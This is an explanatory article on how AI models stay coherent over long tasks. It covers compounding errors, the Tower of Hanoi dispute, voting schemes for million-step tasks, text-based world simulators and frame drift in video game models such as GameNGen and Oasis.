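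Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first mistake, because there is no earlier mistake to imitate. It therefore doesn't affect the lengths in the first table, which assume that a task ends with the first error. In tasks where an agent can continue after a mistake, self-conditioning makes the agent less likely to return to good work.

Some evidence suggests that the same effect occurs in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, resembled self-conditioning. So did 33% of those in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% of those in GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. These estimates are rough, since an agent may repeat a failed search because it has not found a better approach rather than because it is imitating its own errors.

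### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for *N* disks, which is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks they almost never succeeded. They did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in carrying out exact logical steps.

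The formula partly accounts for a sudden collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size should solve 81% at the next, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden drop even though the per-step accuracy never changes.

But Claude's accuracy on each move seems to have depended on the size of the whole puzzle. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If half of all attempts failed by that point, a constant error rate would make about 40% of attempts at the five-disk puzzle fail, yet Claude solved that puzzle nearly perfectly. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

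In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. Models sometimes deliberately cut a long list short and wrote that this was to keep the answer brief. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all their answers were correct, though he ran only a few trials. He also found that another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people.

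Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases from a revised version. They replied that models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. Lawsen's argument about length is weaker, because by Lawsen's own estimate the models had room to write out the moves for about 12 disks, well above the number at which their accuracy collapsed. A model that stops to save space should also leave a correct but incomplete list, not one that goes wrong at move 40.

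The program shows that a model knows the algorithm, which is well known, but not that the model can follow it through hundreds of moves, since a computer would do that part. An agent with access to a computer can avoid the problem in practice, but long-horizon coherence concerns the steps a model has to carry out itself.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the argument about length in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

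The same model reliably solved the river puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of steps alone therefore poorly predicts whether a model will fail.

### A million moves without an error

Five months after Apple's study, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a perfect solution to the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering.

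The system makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains the strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next call. No call includes the rest of the history, so the model can't imitate old errors or lose its place in a long list.

In tests of several models, adding disks barely changed the error rate per move. This suggests that individual moves don't become harder in a bigger puzzle, and that Apple's models did worse because they had to produce all the moves in one answer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at eight disks even though it had to give only a few moves at a time. A likely reason is that it had to work out a plan from the middle of the puzzle, whereas Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt.

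Over a million moves, an error rate of one in a thousand would still produce about a thousand wrong moves. The system therefore samples the model several times for each move and accepts an answer only when it is three votes ahead of any other. Suppose the right move is A and the model outputs A, B, A, A, A. After four answers, A has three votes to one, a lead of only two. The fifth answer makes it four to one, and the system plays A. Usually the first three answers agree and the vote ends there.

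If the answers are independent and the correct move has only one alternative, the correct move wins with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ), where *p* is the per-step accuracy and *k* is the required lead. The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle with *p* = 99.9%.

| Lead required | Chance that a wrong move wins | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
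| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows very slowly with task length. At this accuracy, a lead of four would be enough for a billion-step task. But voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. If a model gets a certain step right 40% of the time, voting with a lead of three picks the right answer only 23% of the time.

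Voting also depends on different answers containing different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both of two separate runs. In the full run, however, certain moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of answers. Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and discarding suspect answers removed many of the cases in which the first two votes were both wrong.

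Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly in their addition task. They used a small Gemma model that saw its earlier answers, so every vote was based on the same history. If that history makes the model prone to a particular mistake, most of the votes will probably repeat it. Voting would also have done little to help Gemini 2.5 Pro when it searched for the nonexistent tea in *Pokémon Blue*, because every vote would have relied on the same mixed-up knowledge of the game.

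The method suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. In the Tower of Hanoi, the current position and the last move are enough to determine the next one, and software can easily check whether two answers agree. An agent that runs a shop has no such list of steps. Two sensible orders to a wholesaler may differ in every detail, and the best choice may depend on an email from months earlier. Meyerson and colleagues accept that their method covers carrying out a strategy, not the insight needed to find one, but they report promising early results with a version that splits up large multiplications by itself.

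The million moves are therefore more an achievement of the whole system than evidence that GPT-4.1 mini stays coherent, because the software keeps track of the position and the model only has to make one move at a time. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers, also concludes that models need long tasks divided into smaller ones in this way to remain stable over long sequences.

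### Do errors become more random as tasks get longer?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent a model's errors are by giving it the same task at least 30 times. The paper divides the model's error into bias (the error of its average answer) and variance (how much its answers differ from one another). Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

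For example, suppose two coding agents each attempt two tasks many times, and both succeed in half their attempts. The first agent always solves one task and never solves the other, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second solves each task half the time. If success is scored as 1 and failure as 0, its average result on each task is 0.5. Its squared bias and variance are both 0.25, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.5.

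Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning and the number of actions. This could be partly because harder tasks take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although both were correct about equally often.

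This still doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, because confusion may make a model write more. If length alone were the cause, a larger budget for reasoning should increase error-incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they became no more consistent or slightly less so, though this last trend was noisy. A model can become more reliable even as its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, rises. If its total error falls from 40 to 10 and the part due to variance falls from 10 to 5, its error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

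Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems may cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because they could measure bias only on tasks with a clear correct answer, where they don't believe training had given the models a wrong goal. They add that badly specified goals could make bias dominate as models improve.

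Their measure also misses some failures that matter over a long episode. The programming score records only which tests the code passes, so an agent that fails every test in a different, nonsensical way each time gets an error-incoherence of 0. A shopkeeping agent that derailed over its first delivery in every run would also get 0, although it would clearly lack long-horizon coherence.

Averaging several answers reduces variance. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts. But Hägele and colleagues point out that this is rarely practical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. Meyerson and colleagues could hold a vote because no disk moved until the vote was over. An agent could likewise vote on a draft email before sending it.

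### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The formula assumes that no mistake can be repaired, which is true of an exact list of moves but not of most work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but finds and corrects 90% of those mistakes before they do harm. Only one step in a thousand then causes damage, as if the error rate had fallen tenfold, and the length of task the agent can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

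Many tasks also tolerate a few uncorrected mistakes. An agent with a per-step accuracy of 99% will make about ten bad decisions in a thousand steps. A shop run by the agent can stay in business after ten overpriced orders, but it may fail if one false belief stops the agent from trading.

Asking a model to check its own work has produced mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total on every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy collapsed sooner than it did without them. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

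A separate check can work better. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) describes Halo, a controller that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of error and resets it when it finds them. On a set of competition mathematics problems that took about 28 steps on average, Halo solved 42.7%, compared with 15.8% for a voting method. It corrected 71.2% of the errors it was meant to repair. The benefit was much smaller for a strong mathematical model than for a small general one, perhaps because the stronger model made fewer errors to correct.

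These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their step counts and error rates are weak evidence of the limits of late-2026 models. More recently, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check its own predictions in ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence that a model can find ways to notice its mistakes. But those games let a player try something else after a bad move, so a perfect score doesn't require thousands of flawless steps in a row.

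## Language models as text simulators

A language model can also be the simulator. It is given a description of a situation and an action, and it predicts the situation that follows. This task is called next-state prediction. In a text game, the situation might be a kitchen with a cup in the sink, and the action might be "turn on sink".

### GPT-4 as a game engine

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 small text games about everyday tasks and elementary science. Each game state was a structured list of every object in the game, with properties such as each object's temperature and what it was inside. GPT-4 received the correct current state, an action and, in most tests, the rules of the game. The researchers compared its prediction of the next state with the output of the game's own program.

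"Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?" separates the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on, from changes the environment then makes by itself, such as a cup filling with water. When something did change, GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct effects correctly, but at most 49.7% of the environment's own changes. Its best result for both together was 59.9%. When it had to predict both, it tended to update only what the player had touched, missing some other changes that it predicted correctly when asked about them separately. Many errors involved arithmetic, such as working out a new temperature.

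Four of the researchers scored 80% on a sample from the five games GPT-4 found hardest, compared with about 50% for GPT-4. This comparison is only rough, because they chose the sample so that GPT-4 would get about half of it right.

All these tests covered a single step. Wang and colleagues calculated that at 59.9% accuracy per step, GPT-4 would get ten steps in a row right less than 1% of the time. This assumes that something changes at every step, but the result is similar if nothing changes at some of them. GPT-4 got 63.5% of those steps right in the same setting, so it would complete a run with five steps of each kind about 0.8% of the time.

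### Later models over whole episodes

Later work shows that a small model can simulate an environment much better after training on records of it. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on tens of thousands of recorded sessions per environment. They then let agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulation and replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the agents' success rate when they work in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that working in the simulation did not lower the agents' success rate in the real environment.

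| Environment | One step: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | One step: trained Qwen2.5 | Whole tasks: consistency ratio of trained Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science laboratory) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The ALFWorld results fit the formula for compounding errors. A successful ALFWorld run takes about 21 turns, judging from the recordings used in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*. At the trained model's unrounded accuracy of 99.87% per step, 97% of runs that long would have no errors, which is close to the measured ratio. At Claude's accuracy of 77%, fewer than 1% would be free of errors. The TextWorld results don't fit the formula because the scoring counted a one-step prediction as wrong if it described the right state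 in different words.

These ratios come from favourable conditions. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, so it didn't have to generate details such as the contents of a closed drawer. A high ratio also means little when the agent is weak. GPT-4o mini completed 7.69% of ALFWorld tasks in the real environment and the same share on replay, for a perfect ratio of 1.00.

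The simulator also did worse when an agent behaved unlike the one in its training data. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, GPT-4o mini's ratio was 0.49 when all the training sessions came from GPT-4o, and 0.81 when they came from four agents. In WebShop, the main difficulty was inventing realistic results for searches. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

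*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) measures how accuracy changes as a simulation goes on. A program computes how a small world develops, and the model has to predict the changes in each successive stretch of time. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses a change or predicts a wrong one. The table gives the combined results of seven models.

| Information given to the model | Score at the start | Score at the end |
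|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| General description, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| General description, true changes reported after each action | 0.43 | 0.39 |

With only a general description, the models predicted which processes would occur much better than they predicted the values those processes would produce. Feedback nearly stopped the decline, because each prediction could start from the true state instead of the model's own guess. The study mostly tested smaller 2026 models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, so stronger ones might do better.

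Prediction is even harder when there are other players. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested models on Diplomacy, a board game in which several players move at once. After five steps, each predicted from the model's own previous predictions, most models almost never got the whole board right.

### Why swapped objects are hard to track

Suppose five boxes hold the letters A to E in order. Someone swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The final order is C, D, E, B, A. The second swap moves A to box 5 only because the first swap put it in box 3, so the effect of a swap can depend on the ones before it.

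Language models are usually transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer works on the whole text at once, using the results of the layer below. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so a longer list of swaps passes through the same number of layers as a shorter one.

Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the boxes, so a network could save layers by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps would take three rounds and 1,000 would take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a network with a fixed number of layers would eventually run out.

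Is there a cleverer method that always needs the same number of layers? Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain why there probably isn't. Their argument rests on two proved results and one unproved conjecture:

- A transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems, and their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
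- Tracking five swapped objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper as the input grows, in proportion to its logarithm.
- The conjecture is that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

If the conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through swap lists of every length in a single pass. But a fixed number of layers is enough in principle to track four objects, or to tell whether a light is on after any number of flips of its switch.

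The theorem also doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail. If each layer could do one round of combining, 30 layers would be enough for about a billion swaps. When a large model loses track of a short list, a more likely explanation is that it never learned an efficient method. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked Google's gemma-4-26b where objects were after a series of swaps and made it answer immediately. The model could report the last swap but failed to work out the new positions.

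A model avoids the limit on layers if it writes out the arrangement after every swap. It writes C B A D E after the first swap and C B E D A after the second, so each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) cites proofs that one or two layers are then enough to track any number of objects. The proofs show that such a network exists, but not that training will produce it.

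Written steps take up space in the context window, and a mistake in one line carries over to the next. Their accuracy also depends on the format. In pilot tests for *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), small models got almost no steps right with five unlabelled boxes. The researchers switched to four labelled boxes and had the model restate each swap before writing the new arrangement.

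Many simulated worlds need less of this kind of tracking. To say whether a key is in a drawer, a model often only has to find the last sentence about the key. This may be one reason the trained model did so well in ALFWorld.

### Keeping the state in prose, a database or code

If the conversation is the only record, on every turn the model has to find the relevant facts, work out what is true now, apply the rules and write a reply. It can easily miss a change that produced no text. For example, deleting report.txt in a terminal may print nothing, but trying to open the file many turns later should give an error. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) adds that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to describe accurately in one prompt.

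Another option is to store the state outside the conversation. In Trace2Env, the system in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, the model proposes a reply and a list of changes to a stored record. Ordinary software checks the changes against known rules and saves them. Agents in ALFWorld completed 88% of tasks in this simulation and 85% when the researchers replayed their actions in the real environment. When the simulator was a model given only a prompt, the success rate on replay was 3%. In SciWorld, replay success rose from 45% to 60%, a difference of only six tasks out of 40.

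Trace2Env's improvement can't be credited to the stored record alone, because the system also gives the model a handbook of rules and examples from past sessions. In one ALFWorld task, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", which the game doesn't accept. The prompted model wrote that the box was in place because it lacked this rule, not because it had lost track of earlier events, and the agent continued from there. Trace2Env correctly replied that nothing had happened, and the agent found the right command, "move".

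Single-step tests in seven other environments also suggest that the handbook matters more than the software and stored record. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, the average score was 69.5 out of 100 with a plain prompt, 70.8 with the software and stored record, 74.4 with the handbook, and 75.9 with both. However, these tests supplied the true history before each prediction, so they probably understate how much a stored record helps over a long episode.

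Even with a reliable record, the model has to determine what should change and in what order. In another part of Chen and colleagues' simulator benchmark, a program stores the state of the world and the model turns a story into changes to that state. For example, if a courier brings a card to a guard, who uses it to open a gate, the model has to include the handover even if the story leaves it out. The models satisfied an average of 68% of the cause-and-effect requirements when they received a ready-made world, and 36% when they received just a map and had to build the rest.

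A model can also write the whole simulator as code before the episode starts. *Agent World Model* (2026) created 1,000 environments with databases this way. During an episode, the code applies the rules and the database stores the state, so the simulation doesn't depend on the model's memory. Another program can compare the database before and after a task to help judge whether the agent succeeded. The drawback is that the code needs rules for whatever agents might try. If it has no rule for climbing a gate, a player who tries to climb one may get no response.

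Code can also apply a wrong rule consistently. *PatchWorld* (2026) compared code-based simulators with a prompted language model in seven text environments. After five steps, the best code-based simulator scored 0.58 for how closely its words matched the real response, and the language model scored 0.59. This measure is crude because a reply can share most of its words with the correct one and still put an object in the wrong place.

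### Training agents in simulated worlds

Developers want text simulators mainly as practice environments for agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. Practising on real services can be expensive or cause irreversible damage. Alibaba's Qwen team therefore trained *Qwen-AgentWorld* on more than 10 million recorded interactions to imitate terminals, websites, phones and other software.

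The team then used it to simulate about 4,000 environments based on OpenClaw, a platform for general-purpose agents. Training in these environments raised a small Qwen model's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of agent tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model not specially trained as a simulator, the small model scored 66.7 and 47.8. A better simulator therefore made training more useful, although the tasks lasted at most 50 turns.

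The simulator also needed detailed information about the world it was simulating. One experiment with software tools measured an agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 applications. Practice in a simulator without this information lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator received a description of the hidden state and instructions on how to respond, including when to return errors. The Qwen team concludes that the simulator's information about the state is the main limit on this kind of practice.

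A simulation can be useful without copying reality. The team also trained a search agent in invented worlds, each built around a database of 300 to 500 rows of fictional facts. Its score on a test of real web searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulated results deliberately left out details, so the agent learned to open whole pages, which it did four times per task instead of 2.5, while the agent with the live search engine learned to open fewer. But searching doesn't change the facts in the database, so the result is weak evidence that the simulator could keep track of a changing world.

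Some uses of a simulator need only one accurate prediction. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate a purchase before making it. With up to two such checks per task, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and the other six agents gained between 1 and 6 percentage points.

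## Video models as game engines and why their pictures drift

An interactive video model generates what the player would see, many times a second, whereas a text simulator describes its world in words. An ordinary game program keeps the state in memory, updates it after each key press and then draws the screen. Early video models had no such stored state, so if the player of a shooting game had 40 bullets left, the only record was the digits "40" in the latest picture.

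### How a model generates a game frame by frame

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, describe GameNGen, a model from Google that imitates the 1993 shooting game DOOM. It is a diffusion model, which means that it creates a picture by starting with random noise and removing the noise in stages. GameNGen repeats the same cycle for every frame:

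1. The software gives the model the last 64 frames and the last 64 actions, such as moving forward or firing. Together they cover a little over three seconds of play.
2. The next frame starts as random noise. Using the past frames and actions as a guide, the model removes the noise in four rounds.
3. A decoder turns the result, which is in a compressed form, into a picture for the screen.
4. The new frame joins the history and the oldest one drops out.

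Each round takes 10 milliseconds and so does the decoder, which allows 20 frames a second.

To get enough training data, Valevski and colleagues trained a separate agent to play DOOM. They recorded its games from its first random moves onwards, so the recordings cover many levels of skill. GameNGen learned from 70 million examples from these recordings. It makes mistakes in parts of the game that the agent never explored.

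### Why the errors feed on themselves

During training, the model predicts each frame from past frames of the real game, a method called teacher forcing. In use, it predicts from its own past frames, each of which is slightly wrong. If it makes a wall a little too bright, its next input contains a brighter wall than any in the training data, so the next frame is likely to be worse, and the one after that worse again. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, which made more new errors when their earlier answers contained errors.

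Valevski and colleagues demonstrated this drift with a player who stands still. Picture quality fell quickly after 20 to 30 frames, or 1 to 1.5 seconds. To counter this, they added random noise to the past frames during training and told the model how much. The model still had to produce a clean next frame, so it learned to repair flawed input instead of copying it. With this training, the same 50-frame sequence showed no loss of quality. They also compared the two versions on 512 recorded stretches of play and found that, without the added noise, the pictures quickly diverged from the real game after 10 to 20 frames.

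GameNGen's headline figure for picture quality is a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 29.4 decibels. PSNR compares a generated picture with the real one pixel by pixel, and this score corresponds to a typical error of about 9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, similar to a heavily compressed photograph. The figure doesn't measure drift, because the model predicted only one frame in each test, using real past frames.

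In games played by people, PSNR fell from 25.1 for the first frame to 19.0 after the model had run on its own frames for three seconds, which means the typical error doubled. Valevski and colleagues say the generated game diverges from the real one mainly because of small differences in movement speed. If the player walks slightly too fast, every wall appears in the wrong place, so the error can grow even when the picture stays sharp.

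### What the human test measured

Ten people watched short clips of GameNGen beside clips of the real game and tried to pick the real one. They were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. In another 150 comparisons, which used three-second clips from 5 to 10 minutes into a session, the raters did no better than chance.

This is good evidence that the added noise controls drift, because raters would have noticed if the pictures had badly degraded after five minutes. It doesn't show that late clips are harder to recognise than early ones, because with 150 comparisons, chance alone can move the result by about eight percentage points either way. The researchers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play.

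The test doesn't measure memory, because a three-second clip is no longer than the history the model is given. Suppose a player kills every enemy in a room, leaves for a minute and returns to find them alive. A rater shown only the return would see an ordinary DOOM room with enemies in it, and couldn't notice the mistake without knowing what happened a minute earlier.

GameNGen preserves some facts for much longer than three seconds. Ammunition and health are shown on the screen. The model can also infer the player's location from the view, and infer from ammunition and health whether nearby enemies are dead. These inferences can be wrong. If the player keeps firing at nothing, an enemy may appear, because the agent in the training data usually fired when enemies were present.

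Giving the model more than two past frames hardly improved its pictures. In a test with shorter training, PSNR was 20.9 with one past frame, 22.0 with two and 22.4 with 64. This is probably because most frames depend almost entirely on the one or two before them, so the rare frames that depend on older events barely affect the average.

### Oasis and the disappearing mountain

The companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of the building game Minecraft, on 31 October 2024. *No Game Engine Required* explains that Oasis generates each frame from the player's key presses, mouse movements and the frames it has already generated. It runs at 20 frames a second. PC Gamer's *AI-generated Minecraft unveiled, showcasing AI's unlimited ability to copy things but worse* reports that Oasis stores no data about the player's world.

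The result is a different failure from drift. In AI Weirdness' *minecraft with object impermanence*, the player looks at a mountain, looks away and looks back, and the mountain is gone. Willison (2024) found that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to make the model create a new world. When the player looks at the sky, the newest frames are almost entirely blue. Once the frames showing the mountain drop out of the history, nothing in the model's input determines what lies below. The model then generates a new landscape that fits the sky and may look as good as the first.

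This weakness is probably harder to see in DOOM than in Minecraft. DOOM's levels are always the same, so a model can learn them in training and recognise a corridor when it comes back into view. Minecraft generates a new landscape for each world, so a model can't learn from training what was behind a particular player.

Oasis also fills gaps with whatever is typical. IFLScience's *The world's first AI generated game is playable by anyone online* reports that items appeared at random in the player's inventory because the model matched what Minecraft players usually carry in similar surroundings. GameNGen makes the same kind of error when a player keeps shooting and it generates enemies that weren't there.

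Training a model to repair flawed frames doesn't help with the mountain, because the frames that showed it are no longer in the input. Later developers have therefore treated remembering places that are out of view as a separate problem.

### Training methods against drift

*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024), published a month before GameNGen, uses noise in a more general way. Every frame in a training video gets its own random amount of noise, so the model learns to complete sequences in which some frames are clear, some are partly hidden by noise and some are missing. When the model generates a long video, the software labels the model's own recent frames as slightly noisy, so the model relies on them less. Its videos of Minecraft and of a 3D maze remained stable for 1,000 frames, while those from versions trained in other ways soon became unstable. The evidence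 for this is sample videos rather than scores.

However, random noise is a poor imitation of a model's real mistakes. *Relax Forcing* (2026) points out that the errors in generated video have a structure that random noise lacks. *LongForcing* (2026), a study from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, found that one model's errors shifted in the same direction across 20 videos. Errors that shift in the same direction, such as a slight excess of colour in every frame, add up over many frames, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

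*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the model to continue from its own flawed frames. During training, the model generates a whole five-second clip, building each frame on those it has just made. It is then adjusted so that its clips become statistically more like those of a larger video model, which generates all the frames of a clip together. If the third frame is too bright, the model is still trained to produce a good fourth frame.

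Huang and colleagues compared the methods on video generated from text prompts, without a player. Some versions generated three compressed frames at a time, and others only one. Generating one at a time triples the number of times a model builds on its own output, so a model prone to drift should score lower. The table gives total scores out of 100 on VBench, which automatically measures video quality and how well a video matches its prompt.

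| Training method | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 82.32 | 78.12 | 4.20 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 82.76 | 80.56 | 2.20 |
| Self Forcing | 84.31 | 84.26 | 0.05 |

All these versions removed noise in four rounds and used the same comparison with a larger model. The last row shows almost no loss, which is strong evidence that the mismatch between training and use causes much of the drift within a five-second clip. The evidence for Diffusion Forcing is weaker. In slower versions that removed noise in many more rounds, it lost 5.71 points, while teacher forcing lost only 3.24.

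Self Forcing is less effective against drift beyond five seconds. Huang and colleagues report that quality still declines in videos much longer than the training clips, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) calls the build-up of errors in such videos severe. *Rolling Forcing* keeps the first few frames in the model's input throughout as a reference. This should work better for a video of one scene than for a game in which the player soon leaves the starting place.

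*LongForcing* attributes the remaining drift to training on short clips. Training on five-second clips never corrects a failure that first appears after 12 seconds. The paper also proves that two models can produce identical short stretches and still never produce the same long video, so it is not enough for every short stretch to look right. For example, a generated kitchen could look normal in every five-second clip while its walls change from white to green over three minutes. The researchers therefore extended the clips for the last stage of training from 81 frames to 321, or from about 5 seconds to 20. In one-minute tests, the model's score for following the player's actions rose by 23.9 points, or 37%.

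The mismatch may not be the only cause. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), researchers have seen colour shifts and blurring even in models that train on their own output.

### How long the pictures last in 2025 and 2026

Real-time models from 2024 often lost quality after about a minute of play, according to *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026). GameNGen lasted longer, but it only had to imitate one game. More recent models can start from a picture of almost any place, which is a harder task.

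*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful outside test. It ran ten publicly available models for up to 180 seconds while an AI agent steered the camera, for example along a road or around an object. Three programs rated the picture quality of individual frames. A model that can interpret images rated their content, meaning whether the geometry made sense, the objects were intact and the scene was rich in detail. The table converts the average rates of change for seven of the models into points per minute, with both scores on a ten-point scale.

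| Model | Published | Picture quality, change per minute | Content, change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | August 2025 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| LingBot-World | January 2026 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | April 2026 | +0.5 | −3.1 |
| DreamX-World | June 2026 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| AlayaWorld | July 2026 | −1.6 | −5.6 |
| LingBot-World v2 | July 2026 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| ABot-World | July 2026 | −3.3 | −3.9 |

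Wang and colleagues conclude that newer models often decline more slowly. Many runs with older models collapsed suddenly, while newer models tended to level off at a usable quality. The second version of LingBot-World, for example, lost content at a little over half the rate of the first. But AlayaWorld and ABot-World both lost content faster than Matrix-Game 2.0, which is almost a year older.

Content declined faster than picture quality in nine of the ten models. In Matrix-Game 3.0, picture quality even improved slightly while the objects in the pictures deteriorated, so a test of sharpness alone would have missed the decline.

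These rates are approximate. Only 327 of more than 1,600 runs had complete scores, and the researchers screened out runs with severe faults, so the true decline may be steeper. Between 9% and 27% of each model's runs lasted more than a minute, but this doesn't measure endurance, because a run also ended when the camera reached its goal.

A second test, WorldRoamBench, lasts 60 seconds and measures how much the attractiveness of the pictures drifts. However, *LongForcing* reports a drift score that also penalises a model for ignoring the player's controls. The published formula is 100 × [1 − *p*(1 − *d*)], where *p* is the share of runs that passed the control test and *d* is the drift itself. Solving for *d* gives the drift without the control penalty.

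| Model | Reported drift | Runs that passed the control test | Drift alone (100 × *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 32.1 | 80% | 15 |
| HappyOyster | 20.6 | 97% | 18 |
| LongForcing | 31.9 | 88% | 23 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 68.8 | 40% | 23 |

LongForcing appears to drift less than half as much as LingBot-World v2, but the whole difference comes from how well the two models follow the controls. The two commercial models, HappyOyster and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, drifted somewhat less than either.

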